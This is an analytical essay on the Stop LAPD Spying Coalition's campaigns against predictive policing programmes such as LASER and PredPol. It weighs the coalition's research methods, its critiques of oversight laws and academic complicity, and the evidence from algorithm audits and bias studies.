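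The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's worry about timing underlies the five premises. New York passed the POST Act during the protests of 2020, when crowds were demanding that cities defund the police. "No one is marching for police self-auditing and impact policies," the coalition wrote. It feared that politicians would offer an easy reform and that the pressure for bans would fade. According to the coalition's later essay, the act's own supporters were calling it "weak" within months. But in the Bay Area, oversight laws did not end the demand for bans, whether or not they helped bring the bans about. Oakland passed its oversight law in 2018 and banned facial recognition in 2019, and San Francisco and Berkeley also have both.

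### The "predictive policing 2.0" emails

After covering laws, the essay for the LPE Project discusses the academics who support them. It reports that in May 2019, a month after LASER ended and while PredPol was still running, Ferguson emailed an LAPD deputy chief to suggest a "pivot to a more police accountability focus" for "predictive policing 2.0". He put the same idea to the product manager of a predictive policing tool now owned by the company ShotSpotter, asking about a new product "branded solely for police accountability". According to the essay, he added that it need not work differently from the existing product but "would be just pitched differently".

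The coalition reads this as a scholar teaching police and vendors to rename what the public had rejected. The emails, as quoted, also allow a more generous reading. Ferguson had argued publicly since 2017 that police should use data to examine their own conduct, which he called blue data, and a tool that finds patterns in crime might also find patterns in officers' behavior with little change to its code. Still, "pitched differently" is marketing language, and he was offering the police a way to continue data-driven policing while the coalition was trying to end it.

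PredPol did rebrand in 2021 as a company that makes policing more accountable. The essay does not show that Ferguson had a part in this, since he had written to the LAPD and to the maker of a different product. In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, he calls PredPol's change a "branding move" towards exactly what the technocratic lens seeks, and says it leaves the structure of power in policing unchanged. By then, at least, he did not think a new focus on accountability was enough.

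The essay makes a more serious charge against the Policing Project at New York University's law school, whose founder, Barry Friedman, is a leading theorist of democratic control over police. The LAPD hired the project in 2017 to consult the public on body cameras. The project takes money from Axon, which makes body cameras, and the essay says that the LAPD paid Axon $36 million after adopting policies that the project wrote. Axon's funding is an obvious conflict of interest, though the order of events does not prove that the money influenced the policies. The coalition also distrusts the project because, it says, Friedman offered in 2020 to help police "overcome the negative perceptions of tech".

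Some academics share the coalition's suspicion. In the *Journal of World-Systems Research*, McQuade (2021) conceded that reform scholarship may soften the worst abuses, but warned that it could "codify and legitimate" the growth of police power just when abolition had reached the political agenda. He cited Brayne's call for more transparency at the LAPD as an example and criticised her for what she left out about the coalition.

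### Southerland's attempt to use the law against surveillance

Southerland engages with the coalition's argument and accepts more of it than Ferguson does. He names the coalition and its collaborators, Free Radicals, among the groups that think oversight entrenches police technology. He writes that this critique "bears truth", and he shares the goal of abolition, but he rejects the conclusion that abolitionists should leave oversight laws alone.

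Southerland starts from the poet Audre Lorde's line that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house". The abolitionist Ruth Wilson Gilmore has replied that the apostrophe is the important part, because what matters is who owns the tools. Southerland also draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's argument that powerless people can sometimes provoke a crisis in an institution by holding it to its own logic. If a city promises community control, its opponents can hold it to that promise.

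He proposes that campaigners amend the laws, recruit public defenders' offices as allies, and use reports and hearings to build opposition. They might get material like the documents produced under Seattle's law, which revealed that police plate readers recorded 37,000 plates in one day, or about 13.5 million a year. He judges any such effort by whether it shrinks or widens the role of the police, which is close to the coalition's own test.

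Southerland's evidence is less encouraging than his proposal. In San Francisco the police listed 44 surveillance technologies, only two of which had an approved policy, and the law let them keep using the others while they awaited approval. Seattle's file on patrol licence plate readers ran to 353 pages. Working group members from advocacy organisations read such files unpaid and relied heavily on the ACLU's expert to interpret them. This supports the coalition's complaint that reform diverts energy from better fights. Southerland concedes that, apart from bans on particular tools, there is "scant evidence" that these laws have been central to stopping anything. He replies that the laws exist and opponents may as well use them.

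In Los Angeles, by contrast, the coalition helped keep such a law from passing. It later saw LASER and PredPol end without one, a better record than that of Seattle's working group. But a CCOPS law, which the coalition opposes, could have given it the result it wanted in October 2026, when nine city council members, a majority, voted to veto a pilot of Axon plate readers and fell one vote short. If the law had required a majority to approve the technology in advance, those nine votes would have been enough to stop the pilot. Some members might have voted differently had their votes been decisive, however, and the ordinance withdrawn in 2017 might have set other terms.

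## The coalition as a producer of research in critical data studies

The coalition's research rests on the idea that people under surveillance can choose the questions themselves, collect the evidence and decide what it means. Consultation only lets them react to somebody else's proposal, as when residents in Seattle's oversight process commented on files that the police had written. An outside study uses their experience but leaves the interpretation to the researcher. In Brayne's study, a sociologist chose the questions, and police officers answered them.

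*Race after Technology* (Benjamin, 2019) describes a coalition workshop at which the facilitator argued that residents' testimony is data, because they know how it feels to be watched even though they might not know what an algorithm is. Organisers had asked people what they thought the police predictions were based on. One answered that if officers patrol only Crenshaw, a historically Black district, and stop only Black people there, that is where they will find something. This answer describes a feedback loop. It fits LASER, in which stops added points, much better than PredPol, which used reports of property crime. Testimony can suggest how a system works, but someone still has to check it against records.

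Roderic Crooks, who studies technology at the University of California, Irvine, takes a stronger view in *Seeking Liberation* (2022). He calls people in minoritised communities, those disadvantaged by a society's power relations, experts in the oppression they live with. He writes that a scholar's description of it would be "redundant" to them. That is plausible for street stops but less plausible for LASER's points, since most people who received them did not know the points existed.

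### From street conversations to police records

Khan recalls in *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023) that before the coalition went public, its founders spent six to eight months talking to unhoused people, day labourers, undocumented immigrants and others. They asked what surveillance and "being a suspect" meant to people, according to The Intercept's *L.A. Activists Want to Bring Surveillance Conversation Down to Earth* (2016). The answers moved the group away from the legal language of privacy. Khan came to define surveillance as gathering information "with the intent to cause harm". This expresses what people feared, but it assumes harmful intent, which research ought to treat as an open question. Under Khan's definition, the plate-reader search that found the copper thieves' car would count as surveillance only if it was meant to do harm.

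For *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, the coalition combined a survey, focus groups and police records. The Intercept reported that the 300 survey respondents varied in location, race, age and gender, but this does not make them a random sample, so the percentages describe the respondents and not the city. One focus group participant said that police "already know who you are by the time they stop you". Bulletins in the police records gave officers names, photographs and addresses, which is one way they could have known, but the records do not show that this participant was ever the subject of a bulletin.

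The records also showed how much judgement went into the half of LASER that dealt with places. One LAPD document listed questions for analysts about the people in a neighbourhood, such as whether they were "playing chess in the park" or dealing drugs on the corner. Members decided what to request by asking who funded and staffed the programme and who else worked with the police, which led them to request the LAPD's federal grant application. Residents' testimony could not have revealed either document.

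Reading the records took longer than getting them. Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer and organiser with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, said dozens of members went through them together for a year or two before the group wrote anything. He values this shared study more than the finished reports because it prepares people to investigate the next programme. Khan tells newcomers that an algorithm is like a milkshake maker, in that things go in, a product comes out, and everyone forgets the ingredients. The comparison draws attention to the data but doesn't explain how the software weighs it, which a technical audit would examine.

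The coalition says it does not look to the courts for remedies, yet by 2021 it had sued the LAPD four times for records. The two positions are compatible if the lawsuits are meant to get evidence rather than to reform the police. But research by residents still depends on lawyers and on a state law that makes police records public.

The coalition also collects data on the police. Its Watch the Watchers project began on May Day 2014 with members filming officers, and later became a website of officers' photographs and other public records. At one protest, Khan said, members looked up the officers who arrived and announced their rank, division and overtime pay. The coalition's objection to collecting data about named people therefore depends on who holds the data and what power they have.

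### *Automating Banishment*

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Automating Banishment* (2021) extended this research from police programmes to land. More than two dozen people worked on it for 15 months, according to WRAP (2021), a homelessness advocacy group. They used hundreds of LAPD documents, including patrol maps, officers' mission sheets and emails. The coalition argues that data-driven policing helps clear poor people from land that others want to develop, and that this continues a history of colonisation.

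The inquiry grew out of the map that showed PredPol's boxes around the edges of Skid Row rather than inside it. Members concluded that the map reflected gentrification, because new residents, businesses and property owners at the edges were supplying the crime reports, which brought patrols to the boundary between the poor district and the new investment. Members then studied business improvement districts, through which property owners organise private security, and the city prosecutors who bring nuisance cases that can end in eviction.

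The map has a simpler explanation. PredPol forecast burglary and car crime, and people who live in tents have no houses and few cars, so they would report few of these crimes. The algorithm would therefore leave the middle of Skid Row blank even if nobody had steered it towards developers' interests. This supports part of the coalition's case, because it means the software directed police towards the losses of people with property, but it does not show that the patrols displaced anyone. Comparing Skid Row's edges with streets that had as many cars but no redevelopment would help separate the two explanations.

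*Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (Rahman, 2022) links race and housing to police planning using a document from LASER's designers. The designers proposed more targeted policing in areas with a higher percentage of African-American residents and in areas with fewer owner-occupied homes. This is strong evidence that the planners considered race and housing directly. Rahman says they did this analysis when designing LASER, but the document dates from June 2016, almost five years after the programme started, so it can only have influenced LASER's later growth.

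Rahman also reports that police killed at least six people in LASER zones during six months of 2016. All were Black or Latino, and four were shot in the back. The zones covered places where gun violence was already concentrated, so police shootings might have been more common there without LASER. The deaths are a reason to examine what officers were told about the zones, but the number alone is not enough to conclude that LASER caused them.

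### *The Algorithmic Ecology* and tests of PredPol

In March 2020, the coalition published *The Algorithmic Ecology* with Free Radicals, a group founded by what its member Alexis Takahashi calls "disillusioned science students". *The Algorithmic Ecology* is a method for mapping the people, institutions and ideas around an algorithm. In Broken Pencil's *cut along the black lines*, the two groups list the method's main questions: who created the algorithm, who wrote the code, who benefits, what human logic it uses and what ideologies it upholds. They also made the method into a zine, a small home-made booklet, with a blank map on the back for readers to fill in.

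Applied to PredPol, it starts with the software, which turned records of past crimes into boxes on a map, and then moves outward to the police department. The LAPD automatically sent PredPol new data every two hours and gave officers the boxes each day, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Predpol*. The data came from crime reports and calls for service, so before the calculation began, someone had already decided to call the police or an officer had decided what to write down.

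Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led the team from four universities that made the software, and he founded the company that sold it. The federal Bureau of Justice Assistance sponsored the LAPD's use of both PredPol and LASER, and the UCLA Foundation bought a stake in the company.

*This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops* (Wang 2017) examines the ideas that made PredPol seem reasonable. It begins with a 2011 paper from Harvard's Kennedy School and the National Institute of Justice that called for a "radical reformation of the role of science in policing". PredPol's mathematics came from models of earthquake aftershocks, which happen regardless of what anyone decides. Benjamin objects that crime data are different because in policing "the weathermen are also the ones who make it rain", meaning that the police help produce the data used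 to predict crime.

Each step adds someone whom a campaign can put under pressure. Rahman says the coalition wants this because, if organisers fight a single programme, officials will agree that it was bad, drop it and return with one designed to survive the same criticism. The method's weakness is that it records connections without measuring them. A map of PredPol would include the UCLA Foundation even if its stake was trivial and the money did not change what the software did.

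Tests of the algorithm have the opposite strengths. A test of accuracy counts how many crimes occur inside the boxes. It can show that PredPol forecasts car theft well, but not whether police should use car theft to decide where officers go. A test of bias examines who lives inside the boxes. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, found that in 27 jurisdictions, a majority of those it studied, the areas PredPol targeted most had a higher proportion of low-income households. It had to use census areas much larger than the boxes, so the people inside a particular box might differ from their neighbours. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* uses nearly random changes in where the boxes fell to separate the effects of patrols from the risk that already existed.

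All these tests could, in principle, have favoured PredPol. No result of *The Algorithmic Ecology* would count as a pass, since its makers want to abolish the institutions behind the algorithm. It is therefore a tool for planning a campaign and a poor way to find out whether an algorithm is harmful. But bias tests have a political weakness, because a vendor can respond by repairing the algorithm. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), an interview study in Chicago, concludes that evidence of bias can serve either to challenge predictive policing or to affirm the status quo.

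### What other researchers take from the coalition

Among scholars who discuss the coalition, Benjamin comes closest to presenting it as a model. She uses it as an example of organising and adopts its view that testimony is evidence. But she claims more than the testimony supports when she writes that predictive policing software will "always" be more likely to send police to neighbourhoods like Crenshaw. PredPol's boxes around Skid Row show that where the software sends police depends on which crimes it forecasts.

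*Numbers will not save us* (Crooks and Currie, 2021) uses the coalition only as a source, citing the 2018 report once for the point that technology companies support police surveillance. But its theory explains a problem in the coalition's work. When officials demand data, poor communities have to spend time proving harms that they and the state already know about, and the benefits often go to outside experts. One young organiser in South Los Angeles told the researchers that universities had used her group's database of police killings without helping to maintain it.

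Crooks and Currie suggest that organisers use data to mobilise people against an opponent rather than to reach agreement with officials. The coalition did this when it demanded an audit of programmes it wanted to end regardless of the findings. But the audit also worked in the conventional way, by giving a police chief reasons to act, so the two uses of data are less separate in practice than in the theory.

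In *Seeking Liberation*, Crooks cites *The Algorithmic Ecology* to support his claim that research has done little to keep data-intensive technology out of policing. The coalition is an awkward source for that claim because its own research helped bring about the audit that preceded the end of LASER. His complaint applies better to universities, where he thinks critical data studies too often describes injustice without trying to undo it. In an interview about his book on technology in schools (Tan, 2026, *Roderic Crooks on his book, Access Is Capture*), he does accept community demands for data if they arise from people's own living conditions.

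Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which ended with the owner giving up the system in at least one place. They mainly cite the coalition as a source on how companies rebrand, though they also list it among advocacy efforts that researchers should support. They consulted a different group, the Surveillance Resistance Lab, about the experience of organising. They also say that PredPol changed its name a month after the LAPD stopped using its software, an error that a closer look at the campaign would have caught. The LAPD stopped in April 2020, and the company changed its name in 2021.

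Others use documents that the coalition obtained. An essay in Open Assembly, a publication of the California Institute of the Arts, analyses one of these, a poster announcing to officers that "LASER is here!" In the essayist's own interpretation, the bright lettering makes a police campaign seem clean and playful.

### The campaign against academic complicity

The coalition includes universities in its map of policing because academics designed PredPol, tested it and gave it scientific standing. It also accuses UCLA researchers of helping to develop and evaluate the Community Safety Partnership, an LAPD community policing programme. Its Academic Complicity Work Group produces zines for students and staff. One of them, *From Academic Complicity to Academic Rebellion*, is partly a recruitment tool. Another, *Data Fix-ation*, criticises reforms that rely on better data. But the coalition's *Organizing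 against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities* adds that the group does not think "data can never be useful".

The campaign against Brantingham drew support from academics. In 2019, 68 UCLA professors and graduate students wrote to the LAPD condemning his work on predictive policing, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Stop LAPD Spying Sues LAPD for Communications with Widely Condemned UCLA Professor* (2021). In June 2020, more than 1,400 mathematicians signed a letter that singled out his work.

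In July 2020 the coalition asked the LAPD for its emails with Brantingham. The department found more than 1,690 records but released none, saying a review would be "unduly burdensome", so the coalition sued. UCLA gave a similar reason for withholding Brantingham's messages, but it did release records of its foundation's stake in PredPol. The coalition concludes from these records that the university "profits off of PredPol's harm". A stake creates a financial interest, but an investor profits only if the company pays out or the shares gain value.

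The researchers' published Los Angeles field trial found that the software did better than police analysts, and their later study found no significant difference in the share of minority people among those arrested. "This is not Minority Report," Brantingham also said, referring to the film in which police arrest people for crimes they have yet to commit. He was right that PredPol, unlike LASER, named no individuals.

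The coalition calls the technology "discredited", which is too strong if it means the forecasts were no better than guesses. The trial is the best available evidence on that point, although several of the people who ran it stood to gain from the product. The 2019 audit is better evidence about ordinary use, and it could not show a benefit. The finding on arrests does not answer the coalition's objection to the disparities that existed before the software.

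The coalition works with academics, and counts some among its members, but asks researchers to answer to the people whom police target. In Khan's view, "incredible academic work" comes from researchers who follow a community's experience. Two scholars spoke at the launch of *Automating Banishment* (Haymarket Books, *Automating Banishment*). Melendez's *Building Power Against the Stalker State* describes a project she carried out with the group as a UCLA planning student.

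That demand may put pressure on researchers to leave out findings that hurt the movement they answer to. The coalition resisted that pressure when it published the Skid Row map, which did not fit the feedback-loop theory. But it interprets its findings as reasons for abolition, and few people outside the movement have checked its interpretations as closely as the coalition has examined PredPol.

### Los Angeles and other cities

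The coalition describes its organising as having "national, and international implications", and the Astraea Foundation, which funds activist groups, presents the end of the Chronic Offender Bulletins as a successful abolitionist campaign. Much of that success depended on local conditions. The coalition had a home in LA CAN, which had organised in Skid Row for decades, and a co-founder with long experience in the city. It could question the police commissioners in public every week, and an Inspector General could examine the programmes. It also had volunteers who could spend more than a year reading records and lawyers who could go to court for them.

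The choice of target probably helped too. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations give up stand-alone algorithms much more easily than algorithms that other systems depend on. The LAPD could drop PredPol without rebuilding anything else. Palantir's software connected many databases, and the department kept it despite the coalition's demands. A group in another city could copy all of the coalition's methods and still fail if its police relied on software more like Palantir's.

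*The Algorithmic Ecology* has spread more widely than the rest of the coalition's work. Oulmane reports in *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies* that people have used it to map campaigns against bail reform, gang databases and FOSTA-SESTA, a pair of US laws on online sex trafficking. A university course assigned it as reading in 2024 (NU Tech Ethics, *Algorithmic Ecology*, 2024). This is good evidence that others find the tool useful for thinking about a campaign. However, the list of uses comes from a description of the makers' own workshop and does not include the campaigns' outcomes.

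Similar work elsewhere may not have drawn on the coalition's. *Digital Defense Playbook* (Gangadharan, Saba and Petty, 2018), which contains research-based exercises on data and surveillance for community groups, came out two years before *The Algorithmic Ecology*. In Pittsburgh, the city tested a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public learned of it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University filed a records request and found that officials had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. The city later abandoned the pilot. The students' method resembles the coalition's, but they could have learned it from many other sources. Johnson and colleagues, for example, point to guides by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Lucy Parsons Labs on requesting police records.
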